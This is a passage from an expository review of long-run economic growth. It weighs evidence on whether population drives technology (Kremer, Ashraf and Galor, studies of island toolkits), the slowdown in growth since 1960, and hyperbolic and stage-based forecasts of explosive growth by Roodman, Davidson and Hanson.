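The density figures also support the ranking less clearly than the technology does. The range for Tasmania extends below and above the figure for Australia. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people relative to the quality of its land. This is reasonable, but he makes no similar correction for the Old World, whose land area includes the Sahara and Siberia.

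### Other advantages of larger regions

Better technology can raise a region's population but can't enlarge its territory, so comparing regions by land area avoids the problem that Collins describes. It introduces another problem, because a large landmass is also likely to have more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate. Jared Diamond, whose work Kremer draws on for Tasmania, argued that such species, along with the size and orientation of the continents, determined where farming began and how it spread. Farming could then have supported cities, writing and metalworking in the Old World even if the number of potential inventors made no difference.

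This explanation can account for the lack of farming in Australia but not for the lack of boomerangs in Tasmania, and Diamond himself attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. Length of settlement is a weaker alternative. It fits the Old World, where people had lived longest, but people reached Australia long before the Americas, and the Americas were more advanced.

Contact with other societies may also matter more than population size. Kremer mentions that Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. This fits his theory, but if ideas from outside count, a region's own population is a poor measure of the supposed cause of its progress. Kremer counts all 407 million people in the Old World as one pool of inventors, although he describes technological contact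 across the Sahara as extremely limited.

Population density is an ambiguous measure of technology, too. A fertile region can be crowded even if its people have invented nothing, and in Kremer's theory its larger population would produce more inventions. Density is therefore partly a cause and partly a result of technological progress. To separate the two, researchers need differences in technology that don't depend on population.

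### The effect of an early start in farming

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compare present-day countries by when people there took up farming. They expected countries that started earlier to have had better technology in later centuries. If the Malthusian account is right, these countries should also have had denser populations, but not higher incomes.

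Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500, after controlling for land quality, latitude, access to water and differences between continents. In a typical country, farming began about 4,900 years ago, so starting 500 years earlier would have meant about 11% more people per square kilometre.

An unknown third factor could have caused both early farming and dense population, so Ashraf and Galor use only the differences in farming dates that they can predict from the number of domesticable wild species in each region. They assume that these species affected later population only by making farming start earlier. For the 96 countries where they could apply this method, the estimate is 2.1%, compared with 1.4% without it.

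Ashraf and Galor have income figures for only 31 countries in 1500. In these countries, a 1% longer farming history was associated with 1.3% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person, and the income effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They find a similar contrast for 1 CE and 1000 CE when they replace farming dates with a direct index of technology, which scores each society on a three-point scale for communications, transport, industry and agriculture.

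These results support the part of the feedback in which better technology leads to more people, but they don't test whether more people lead to better technology. Ashraf and Galor treat that second effect as a possible source of bias, and use the domesticable species partly to remove that bias. Their findings also strengthen the main objection to Kremer's comparison. If wild species gave some regions a head start in technology, a large landmass could have been an advantage simply because it had more of those species.

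The results are less reliable than one would expect from a sample of 147 countries, because the population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and McEvedy and Jones may have assumed some of the relationship when making their estimates. Ashraf and Galor also tried Maddison's population figures, but most of these come from the same source. Maddison may also have assumed some of his early income figures, so Ashraf and Galor repeated the income test with less weight on countries that had identical figures. The effects on income stayed small.

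The advantage of an early start in farming shrank over time. Other things equal, a country that had farmed twice as long as another was about 3.8 times as densely populated in 1 CE, but only 2.1 times as densely populated in 1500. If each country's growth had accelerated with its own population, the early starters should have pulled further ahead. Ashraf and Galor think the gains from early farming diminished over time. Later starters could also copy what others had invented, so this convergence is compatible with accelerating growth for the world as a whole.

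### Population size and tools

Anthropologists have tested more directly whether larger populations produce more ideas by counting tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* describes several ways a larger population could have more tools. A larger population has more potential inventors, and a skill is less likely to disappear when more people know it. Groups in contact can also combine their inventions.

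Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact between societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool in each society and measured a tool's complexity by its number of parts. In an example given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited crab trap has sixteen. Larger societies had more types of tool, and their tools had more parts on average. The number of types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people.

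Other samples have given mixed results. An earlier study by the anthropologist Mark Collard and his colleagues found no effect of population size on the toolkits of 20 hunter-gatherer societies around the world. The toolkits varied instead with climate and plant growth, perhaps because people need more specialized tools where food is more likely to run out. Kline and Boyd objected that data from continents don't test the theory without information on contact between groups.

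Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, then studied 40 groups of farmers and herders. This time, population size did predict the groups' toolkits, explaining 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. It remained the only significant predictor after they allowed for rainfall and temperature. They found this effect without adjusting for contact between groups, so they doubted that missing contact data explained the negative result for hunter-gatherers.

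They suggest that population may matter more for people who produce their own food, or that hunter-gatherers share information well enough to make up for small numbers. Population size may also matter only above a certain threshold. The largest hunter-gatherer group in their earlier sample had about 12,000 people, far fewer than many of the farming groups. A later study of North American hunter-gatherers, summarized in *Tool use as adaptation*, again found that environmental risk was the better predictor.

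Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, the Pacific study and the one of farmers and herders, found an effect of population size. Neither accounted for specialization. Larger societies often have full-time smiths or carpenters, who can master harder crafts because they practise them more.

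Six negative results out of eight are strong evidence against a large effect that appears everywhere, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. In a sample of 20 groups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more than half the time. The populations of hunter-gatherer groups also vary less than those of farming groups, which makes an effect harder to detect.

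### Tasmania and the limits of copying

The best-known theory behind these studies comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who developed it to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better. A large population is more likely to include someone who matches or exceeds the person being copied, while in a small one skills can decline from one generation to the next.

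Vaesen and colleagues reject this account. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to produce. Tasmanians kept making more difficult things, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Studies of small societies also suggest that children mostly learn from their parents, whereas Henrich's result depends on people copying the best performer. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* adds the example of Inuit groups of only a few hundred people that had complex tools. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended the population-size approach in *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016).

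If Vaesen and colleagues are right, Tasmania is poor evidence that small populations lose technology. It may still be evidence that they gain it more slowly, which is all Kremer's comparison requires. Mainland Australians could have invented or adopted boomerangs and spear-throwers after Tasmania was separated from the mainland, in which case Tasmanians never had them.

In a laboratory experiment, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that flight distances improved over successive groups only when participants saw one person's work. Seeing more planes may have overloaded their memory. The experiment shows that extra examples don't always help learners, but it provides little evidence about whether a society of a million people invents more than a society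 of a thousand.

### Regional differences and the shape of growth

Kremer also used his theory to predict how dense each population should have been. On a hyperbola with B equal to 1, the reciprocal of population falls by the same amount every year. In terms of density, this becomes

1/d = 1/d₀ − k·T·t

where d is density, d₀ is its starting value, T is land area, t is the number of years and k measures how strongly growth responds to population. The reciprocal falls twice as fast in a region with twice the land, so small differences in density eventually become very large.

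He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre, the estimated world average in 10,000 BCE, and chose k to match the Old World in 1500. The table compares his predictions with the actual densities. The last column repeats the calculation with B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output.

| Region | Actual density | Predicted, B = 1 | Predicted, B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) | 4.85 (matched) |
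| Americas | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| Tasmania | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

With B at 1, the model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania stayed near their starting density, but the Americas had more than six times as many people as it predicts. The atlas's figure for the Americas is at the low end of published estimates, so the true error may be larger. The lower B fits the Americas better but Australia worse. Kremer's version also requires growth to respond to population more than six times as strongly as it does in his regression on world data. He attributes the errors partly to differences in land quality and to uncertainty about the starting population. His prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region.

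The tool studies can't determine the value of B either, because they compare the number of tools at one time, whereas a hyperbola depends on how fast technology improves. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a population of constant size eventually loses tools as fast as it invents new ones, so its stock stops growing. The final stock rises with the square of population for some kinds of invention and with the fourth power for others. In Kremer's simple model, by contrast, a constant population keeps improving its technology by the same percentage every year. Both models predict more tools on larger islands.

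Together, the regional comparison and the positive tool studies moderately support the idea that larger, connected populations develop more technology. They don't show that growth accelerated within any region. Kremer's comparison has only a starting density, which he assumed was the same everywhere, and a density in 1500. Steady growth of 0.044% a year in the Old World, 0.022% in the Americas and almost zero in Australia would match the 1500 densities as well as a perfectly fitting hyperbola.

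## World growth since 1960

The data for the last six decades are good, unlike those for the isolated societies, but they cover only one history rather than several. World output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. On a hyperbola with a scale effect of 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled, but it fell. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about the cause, which determines how useful the older trend is for forecasting.

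### Growth by decade

The table splits output growth in Roodman's series into growth of population and growth of output per person. The last column averages the growth rates that his preferred equation implies for the levels of output at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person | Output growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 4.9% a year | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
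| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% |

Growth fell by more than a third between the 1960s and the 1980s and has only partly recovered since. Under the equation, growth rises throughout the period, reaching just over 7% a year in 2019, twice the actual average since 2010. The gap would be larger if the equation had matched the actual 4.9% growth of the 1960s, because the same scale effect would then have raised growth to about 13% a year in the 2010s.

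Comparing the 1960s with the 2010s gives a scale effect of about −0.2. Starting in the 1980s instead gives about 0.14, because growth was lowest in that decade. Even that is only a quarter of Roodman's estimate for the last 12,000 years.

After the pandemic recession of 2020 and the rebound that followed, world growth returned to its earlier range. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put 2024 growth at 3.3%, according to The Sofia Globe's *IMF October 2025 World Economic Outlook* (2025). In October 2026, it put 2025 growth at 3.5% and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). These figures already include investment in AI infrastructure, which the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called a key factor in keeping growth near 3% despite a war in the Middle East, according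 to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*.

Roodman's data end in 2019, so later years are a small independent test of his model. Under his preferred equation, without further shocks, output would have grown by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, and annual growth would have passed 8%. If actual growth averaged 3% a year, output rose by about 23%.

The older and newer figures are not perfectly comparable. Roodman's levels are in 1990 dollars and use comparisons of national price levels from that time, while the IMF uses more recent comparisons to weight countries. This could shift world growth by a few tenths of a percentage point, which is small next to the gap between 3% and 7%. Roodman used IMF growth rates to extend his series after 2010, so the last row of the table fits well with the figures for 2024 onwards. Both sources adjust for the lower prices in poorer countries,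 which gives fast-growing economies such as China and India more weight than market exchange rates would. Using market exchange rates would therefore make recent growth look slower and the gap larger.

### Growth in the richest countries

World output per person can grow because the most productive economies advance or because others catch up with them. Only the first kind of growth can continue indefinitely, since a country that is catching up eventually runs out of methods to copy. Japan's rapid growth after World War II, for example, was temporary.

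In the United States, which has long been near the frontier, income per person has kept growing at about 1.7% a year for two centuries. Even a modest acceleration would have been noticeable over that time.

Growth in total American output has slowed considerably because population growth has fallen. Output growth fell from about 4.6% a year in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s, assuming income per person grew at its long-run average in both decades.

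In France, Roodman's proxy for the frontier, even growth in income per person has slowed. It fell from 4.3% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s and 0.8% between 2010 and 2019. Part of the early growth came from recovering from the war and catching up with the United States, so the fall exaggerates any slowdown at the frontier. But France had nearly caught up by 1980, so it should have grown faster after that if the frontier had been accelerating.

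World output per person grew faster after 2000 than in the previous two decades, mostly because China, India and other poorer countries were catching up. It rose by 2.4% a year in the 2010s, well above the long-run American rate, but the difference will shrink as more countries approach the frontier. The recent recovery may therefore not be evidence of hyperbolic growth.

### The fall in births

World fertility roughly halved between the early 1950s and the late 2010s. Most of the fall came after the mid-1970s, when women still had about four children each, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and early 1970s and was close to 1% by 2019.

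The UN (2024) expects population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Growth until the peak would average less than 0.4% a year. The UN estimates fertility in 2026 at 2.23 children per woman. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it is 2.19 at most, because in their view the UN has not fully included recent falls in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. They put the level that keeps population stable at about 2.20. The two fertility estimates are too close to show whether the world is above or below that level. The population projections differ much more, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056.

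Rising output no longer leads to more births. Output per person grew by a factor of 3.5 between 1960 and 2019 while fertility fell, so the feedback between population and ideas can't keep population growing hyperbolically.

In a simple version of this explanation, technology depends on the number of people. Because population stopped following its hyperbolic curve around 1960, total output and income per person had to stop following theirs at about the same time.

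The timing doesn't support the simple explanation that output growth slowed because population growth did. Output growth fell by 1.9 percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, and slower population growth accounts directly for only 0.2 of those points. The rest came from slower growth in output per person. Fewer births could not have caused this by reducing the number of inventors, because someone born in 1970 was still at school in the early 1980s. Slower population growth matters more over the longer run, accounting for 0.8 of the 1.4 points by which output growth fell between the 1960s and the 2010s.

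Jones's objection to Kremer's simple model also still applies. The world's population in the 2010s was more than twice that of the 1960s, and many more people had gone to university. Yet income per person grew more slowly than in the 1960s, and the fall in births can't explain the slowdown.

Population would eventually have stopped following a hyperbola even if births had not fallen. Von Foerster's formula requires growth of more than 2.5% a year from about 1987, and 2.5% is roughly the limit for well-fed farming populations. Modern medicine raises that limit somewhat by keeping more people alive, but not nearly to the rates the formula implies for the 2020s. Output has no such biological limit, so the break in the population trend doesn't by itself rule out faster growth in income per person.

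### Research with falling returns

If ideas are getting harder to find, more inventors won't necessarily speed up growth. Bloom and colleagues estimate 1−φ at 3.1, which implies that each time productivity doubles, research effort must rise 8.6 times to keep productivity growing at the same rate. With Roodman's figure of 4.0, it must rise 16 times.

The first estimate implies that research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep productivity growing by 1% a year. As long as research effort grows fast enough, income per person can grow steadily while total output growth falls along with population growth, as in the United States.

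Falling returns to research are a weaker explanation for the sudden drop in the 1970s and 1980s. If research effort had stopped growing, productivity growth that began at 1% a year would have fallen by about 40% over two decades. Growth in world output per person fell by more than that between the 1960s and the 1980s, although research effort was still rising. The end of postwar reconstruction, the oil shocks of the 1970s and economic crises in Latin America probably explain much of the difference. Falling returns also can't explain why world growth recovered after 2000, because ideas did not become easier to find. Poorer countries were adopting existing technology.

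The explanation works best for countries at the technological frontier over periods of several decades. It also fits the evidence that productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If returns to research were already falling before industrialization, but not too steeply, growth could still have accelerated while extra output led to a larger population, then levelled off once it no longer did.

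### A stage of steady growth

In a stage model, growth jumped during the industrial transition and then settled near a new rate, as it had after the arrival of farming, so the plateau needs no special explanation. Garfinkel's single transition would also lead to a plateau.

Growth since 2000 provides a partial test of Hanson's models, which he fitted to data ending in that year. In his sum of four exponentials, the industrial stage grows at 4.6% a year. Roodman's series has grown by 3.7% a year since 2000, but Hanson used data that De Long had adjusted upwards for new kinds of goods. If that adjustment was spread evenly over two centuries and continued at the same pace, it adds 0.7 percentage points and brings recent growth to about 4.3%, fairly close to the model's rate.

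Hanson's preferred model fits less well because it has growth rising slowly from 5% in 2000 towards 11%, whereas actual growth after 2000 stayed below 5% even with the adjustment. The plateau therefore fits a growth stage that had reached full speed by the late twentieth century better than one that was still halfway through its transition.

Neither version predicts the fall in growth from 4.9% in the 1960s to 3.0% in the 1980s, which would have to be noise if the industrial growth rate were constant. Stage models of total output also don't specify how much growth should come from extra people and how much from higher incomes. If an industrial stage has a fixed rate of total growth, income per person should grow faster when population grows more slowly. The world figures from the 1980s to the 2010s fit this pattern a little, but in the United States income per person kept growing at about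 the same rate while population growth fell by more than two percentage points.

People who proposed stage models in 2000 or 2020 also knew by then that growth had stopped accelerating, so they did not predict the plateau. The plateau is still less surprising under their models than under Roodman's equation.

### Chance and missing output

A supporter of the hyperbolic curve could attribute slow growth over the last six decades to bad luck, since Roodman's model allows for large random variation. Its published parameters imply that, starting from output in 2010, there was roughly a one-in-four chance of growth as slow as what occurred through 2019.

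That chance is high only because the model's typical yearly shock is now about ten percentage points. Actual growth since 1980 has typically varied by about one and a quarter points from year to year. With independent shocks of that smaller size, average growth over nine years would usually fall within half a point of the trend, but the equation's prediction was about three points too high.

The shocks could instead be long-lasting, so that one bad period slows growth for generations. But Roodman's model has no such shocks, and a curve that allows them is hard to test, because almost any plateau could count as temporary.

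Official statistics might also miss some growth, since they account poorly for new products. But De Long's adjustment for this raises growth by only about 0.7 percentage points a year, and closing the gap in the 2010s would take about three. Roodman adds that products also improved and became more varied between 800 and 1800. Correcting both periods would therefore raise early growth as well, and would do less to restore the acceleration than correcting only the recent one.

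### Three doublings without acceleration

World output has doubled about three times since 1960, out of between fifteen and sixteen doublings since 10,000 BCE. Doublings are the measure that matters most to the theory, because growth on a hyperbola should speed up with each doubling of output, however long it takes. The plateau since 1960 therefore covers about a fifth of the record by this measure, though only 0.5% of the 12,000 years in Roodman's preferred sample. The data are also better for this period than for any earlier one.

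The end of accelerating growth is strong evidence against extrapolating the hyperbolic curve on the assumption that a larger economy always grows faster, but it is much weaker evidence about earlier history. If feedback between population and ideas produced a true hyperbola until births fell, growth should have stopped accelerating about when it did. If growth instead jumped once around the Industrial Revolution, it should also have levelled off by now. The two accounts differ over whether growth was already rising before 1500, which data from after 1960 cannot settle.

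## Forecasting from a fitted curve

Anyone can extend a fitted curve into the future without explaining why growth changed in the past. The forecast assumes that whatever produced the curve will keep operating, and for the hyperbola that assumption has held up poorly since 1960. Roodman, Davidson and Hanson have all made or examined such forecasts. None puts much trust in the predicted dates, but they disagree about what else in the forecasts is useful.

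### An outside view of growth

Roodman calls his forecast an outside view, a term he takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A builder who estimates from the plans that a job will take three months is taking an inside view, while checking how long the last twenty similar jobs took would give an outside view. Kahneman and Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add outside-view evidence to an inside view.

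For the world economy, the inside view is the conventional forecast of growth at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman notes that even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. Income per person in the United States has grown by 1.7% a year, and the two rates add up to 2.4%. This forecast excludes another change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Roodman therefore uses the long record to estimate how much growth rates tend to change as the economy gets larger. He hopes that the conflict between the two forecasts will expose weaknesses in both, and he doesn't average them.

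Unlike the builder, who has twenty jobs to compare, a forecaster has only one economic history of the world and must decide which part of it counts. Two centuries of steady American income growth are also an outside view, and they support the conventional forecast. Roodman accepts that human affairs may follow different patterns in different eras, but he thinks that declaring a complete break adds an unnecessary assumption. His argument is weakened because growth has already left the curve, at least partly because births have fallen.

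In his essay, Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, so nobody can be sure the current one will last. The comparison supports his point less than it seems to, because output in his series grew by only about half during the slow first millennium CE but has doubled about three times since 1960. If growth were hyperbolic, three doublings should have been enough to bring the acceleration back.

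### Why the curve can't reach infinity

Johansen and Sornette suggested that a singularity is a sign that a model is being used outside the conditions it suits, where something that was safe to ignore starts to matter. Roodman agrees and names three things his own models leave out.

One omission is the time that growth takes. His equation treats investment and invention as a continuous flow whose effects spread instantly. This simplification does little harm when the economy grows by 1% a year, but it may be badly wrong at 1% an hour. A simulation that moves forward in separate steps never reaches infinity, but output still explodes, and the simulation stops only when the numbers become too large for the computer to store.

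His models also leave out most of people's choices. They fix the share of output that goes into each input, apart from a simple adjustment for technology. If output were doubling every few years, people would presumably change how much they saved, how long they studied and how many children they had, and they might do so in advance if they saw the change coming. Roodman doesn't say whether these responses would speed growth up or slow it down. One such response, the demographic transition, weakened the feedback.

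Production also faces physical limits. It depends on a flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and it turns ordered materials into waste. Economic models usually ignore this and assume that production leaves machines and land unchanged, apart from wear that doesn't depend on how heavily people use them. Roodman thinks the energy flow effectively caps output. In principle, people could come to value things that need hardly any energy, but he considers this academic.

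### Resource depletion in a simulated economy

To see what a physical limit might do, Roodman returned to his simulated economy that barely changes for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. In the original version, the stock of natural resources never changes. In the new one, resources regrow slowly and production destroys them. Leaving aside any effect of technology on the damage, the stock R changes by

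dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

where Y is output and R starts at 1. The stock regrows by 0.1% a year, and each unit of output destroys a hundredth of a unit of resources. Resources therefore increase as long as output is less than a tenth of the stock.

For a long time output is far below that level. The growing stock raises production and brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But once output takes off, the damage overtakes the regrowth. Resources plummet and output soon falls to zero.

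The collapse is so sudden because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the equation for output. Losing half of them reduces output by only 7%, and losing 90% reduces it by 21%. Rapid growth in technology and capital can easily outweigh losses of that size. The shortage has a large effect only once almost no resources are left. The simulation also fixes the investment shares, so nobody in it can respond by investing differently.

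Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic, partly for that reason. He chose the two new numbers for illustration, so the simulation does not estimate how likely a collapse is. But it shows that an economy can have the same accelerating feedback without producing infinite output, so the infinity in his simpler models is not a good reason to reject every model of this type.

Roodman concludes that the human system may be inherently unstable, and that pandemics, nuclear war and AI are among the ways it could fail. In the essay, he expects a mixture of explosive and destructive tendencies. This conclusion is more believable than a date for infinite output but much harder to test, because an explosion, a collapse or large swings would all fit it. Only long periods of steady growth would count against it, and income per person in the United States has already grown steadily for two centuries.

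### Moving the date of explosive growth

Roodman's model gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. When Davidson began his research on explosive growth, he was inclined to trust this forecast more than the conventional ones, but he later changed his mind. He had favored it because it used far more history and because the theory behind it was meant to explain technological progress, whereas many conventional forecasts assume a rate for it.

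His main reason is that the theory behind the model assumes that extra output leads to extra people, which has not been true in the richest countries since about 1880. He puts more trust in models in which population no longer follows output and ideas get harder to find. These models predict that growth will slow if population levels off. Hyperbolic growth is still possible with a constant population, but Davidson points out that it requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the last hundred years.

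He also objects to the starting point, because the model's median forecast for 2020 was 7% growth, when the most advanced economies were growing by about 2%. In the model, growth doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Growth must double 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. The forecast therefore starts halfway to explosive growth and leaves out the earlier doublings, which would take longer.

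Davidson made rough adjustments that forced growth in 2020 to a more realistic rate and left the scale effect in place:

| Growth in 2020 | Median year in which growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's model) | 2043 |
| 3.5% (average world growth over the previous 20 years) | about 2075 |
| 2% (recent growth in the most advanced economies) | 2110 to 2140 |

The formula for a plain hyperbola with B at 0.55 gives about 2040, 2066 and 2105, so the starting growth rate accounts for most of the delay. The middle row is the fairest comparison for world output as it stands. The last row makes more sense if catch-up growth in poorer countries is about to fade. Davidson warns that his adjustments could overcorrect if growth in recent decades has been unusually slow.

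Any forecast that starts from the current growth rate has a further weakness. If growth stays near 3%, the forecast date of the explosion gets a year later every year.

Davidson still thinks the model shows that growth could accelerate dramatically. He also considers it a guide to how fast the economy might grow if population could once again expand with output. That could happen through a return to Malthusian conditions, human cloning or advanced AI. But forecasters can't infer from past output when any of these will arrive, so Davidson rejects using the 2043 date as evidence about when AI will transform the economy.

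### Steady growth, explosive growth and ignorance

In his 2021 report, Davidson compares two simple extrapolations, one from the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries and the other from the acceleration of world output. World output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Because the second tenfold rise took much less time than the first, a naive forecaster would expect 30% growth within a few decades.

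That forecast is already overdue. On a hyperbola, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. The rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500 years, so the rise to 30% should have taken about 50 and ended in the 1950s. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses past doubling times as a guide to the future, but its figures have the same problem. They come from De Long and show output doubling in the 20 years to 1960, the 15 years to 1975 and the 20 years to 1995.

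Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future because its data are newer and better. Over longer periods, he gives increasing weight to the acceleration. He also describes an "ignorance story", in which a forecaster trusts neither theory nor curve. Growth rates have risen greatly before, and about 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise. This is a reasonable argument against certainty, but we can't use it to determine whether the chance of explosive growth is 2% or 40%.

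Economists who have answered surveys don't expect explosive growth. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson found, their average forecast for growth in income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. Davidson gives several reasons to be cautious about these results. The survey showed the economists only twentieth-century data and didn't ask about outcomes they considered unlikely. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Asking about average growth could also hide a late explosion. If growth were 2% until 2095 and 30% for the next five years, the average from 2020 to 2100 would be only 3.6%.

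*The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth in the magazine Asterisk, warns more generally that economists simplify their models in ways that matter little under familiar conditions but are more likely to matter the further conditions move from those. Growth of 30% a year is far from familiar, since a decade of it would raise output as much as about ninety years at 3%. The warning applies equally to conventional models used to rule out explosive growth.

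### Hanson's next stage

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much output grows before a new stage begins and in how much faster the new stage is. It doesn't require continuous acceleration. In his preferred model, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, about 1/144 of farming's. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks for the next stage.

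The table shows the forecasts in the May 2000 revision of Hanson's paper. Each date or doubling time comes from assuming that one earlier stage or transition will repeat.

| Forecast | Sum of four exponentials | Preferred three-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the next stage, based on earlier human stages | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Start of the next stage, based on the growth of animal brains | 2162 | 2072 |
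| New doubling time | about 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The preferred model has only two earlier human stages to forecast from, and both give dates that had already passed when Hanson wrote. He gets later dates by counting only how much each stage grew while it was the largest part of the economy. The human stages then give 2067 and 2075, and animal brains give 2120. The data don't show which way of counting is right.

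The doubling times in the preferred model look more consistent, and Hanson calls the estimate remarkably precise. But one of the three doubling times comes from comparing the hunting economy with animal brains, so only two are based on economic transitions. All three assume that the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never sustained. If it doubles about every 20 years, which is closer to recent experience, industry grew only about 45 times faster than farming. If the next transition sped up growth by the same factor, the economy would then double about every five months.

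The choice of model makes an even larger difference. A doubling time of two weeks would multiply output by tens of millions in a year. A doubling time of four years, the slowest in the table, means growth of 19% a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

When Hanson refitted his preferred model to data up to 1900, the model's date for industry's takeover moved by 40 years, but the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concludes that such models predict speeds better than dates. However, this check compares two fits of the same model, so it doesn't show that the economy will ever reach the predicted speed.

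His own projections have varied too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list message, he suggested a faster stage within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version of the 2000 paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new stage within a century and a doubling time measured in days. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he projected a transition of ten years or less, followed by a doubling time of about a month.

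The word "weakly" is important. A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because few people who hear it will live to see it fail. A participant in the online discussion *Phase transitions and AGI* argued that even if history consists of stages, we have extremely little information about the time between them. Hanson agrees that nobody can be very sure of such patterns, but he thinks it would be crazy to ignore them. His calculation is a poor guide to timing and is more useful as a reminder that the present stage may not be the last.

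He also suggests that a new stage could be spotted in advance, because it should begin as a small part of the economy that grows at its own fast rate long before it affects the total. In 2000 he pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling in capability every one to two years for decades. But many fast-growing activities slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy, so rapid growth in one sector is weak evidence of a new stage.

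### How much the shape of history matters

Garfinkel reviews the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concludes that we have less reason to expect a future growth explosion than we would if history clearly followed a hyperbola. He doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible or that growth will stay at its present rate.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the long acceleration to support his view that this could be the most important century in history. He responds to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. His best guess is that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled this out, he would replace the hyperbola with a series of stages. Hanson's projection suggests that stages could also lead to a dramatic acceleration this century.

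Karnofsky's case also relies on economic theory about what would happen if technology could do the work of people. That theory doesn't depend on ancient population figures, although he accepts that a poor historical fit would weaken his overall case. He also wants to answer people who demand especially strong evidence for any forecast that breaks with constant growth. To do that, he only needs to show that growth has changed greatly before, which is true whether history follows a hyperbola or a series of stages.

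An example with invented numbers shows where Garfinkel and Karnofsky differ. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth this century a 40% chance if history was hyperbolic and a 10% chance if it was not. If she thinks the two histories are equally likely, her overall estimate is 25%. If Garfinkel persuades her that the chance of a hyperbolic history is only one in four, her estimate falls to 17.5%. But if she gives explosive growth a 35% chance without a hyperbolic history, the same change of mind lowers her estimate only from 37.5% to about 36%. Karnofsky's argument requires the chances of explosive growth with and without a hyperbolic history to be fairly close.

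They may be close if the alternative is a series of stages, each much faster than the last. They are less likely to be close if growth has made only one lasting jump since farming began, for reasons specific to the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's note deals mainly with the first alternative, while Garfinkel's argument concerns the second. Karnofsky says there are no very strong reasons to expect stages to follow a regular pattern. His reply therefore gives good support to the claim that an explosion is plausible, but much less to any particular probability.

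### Forecasts from five curves

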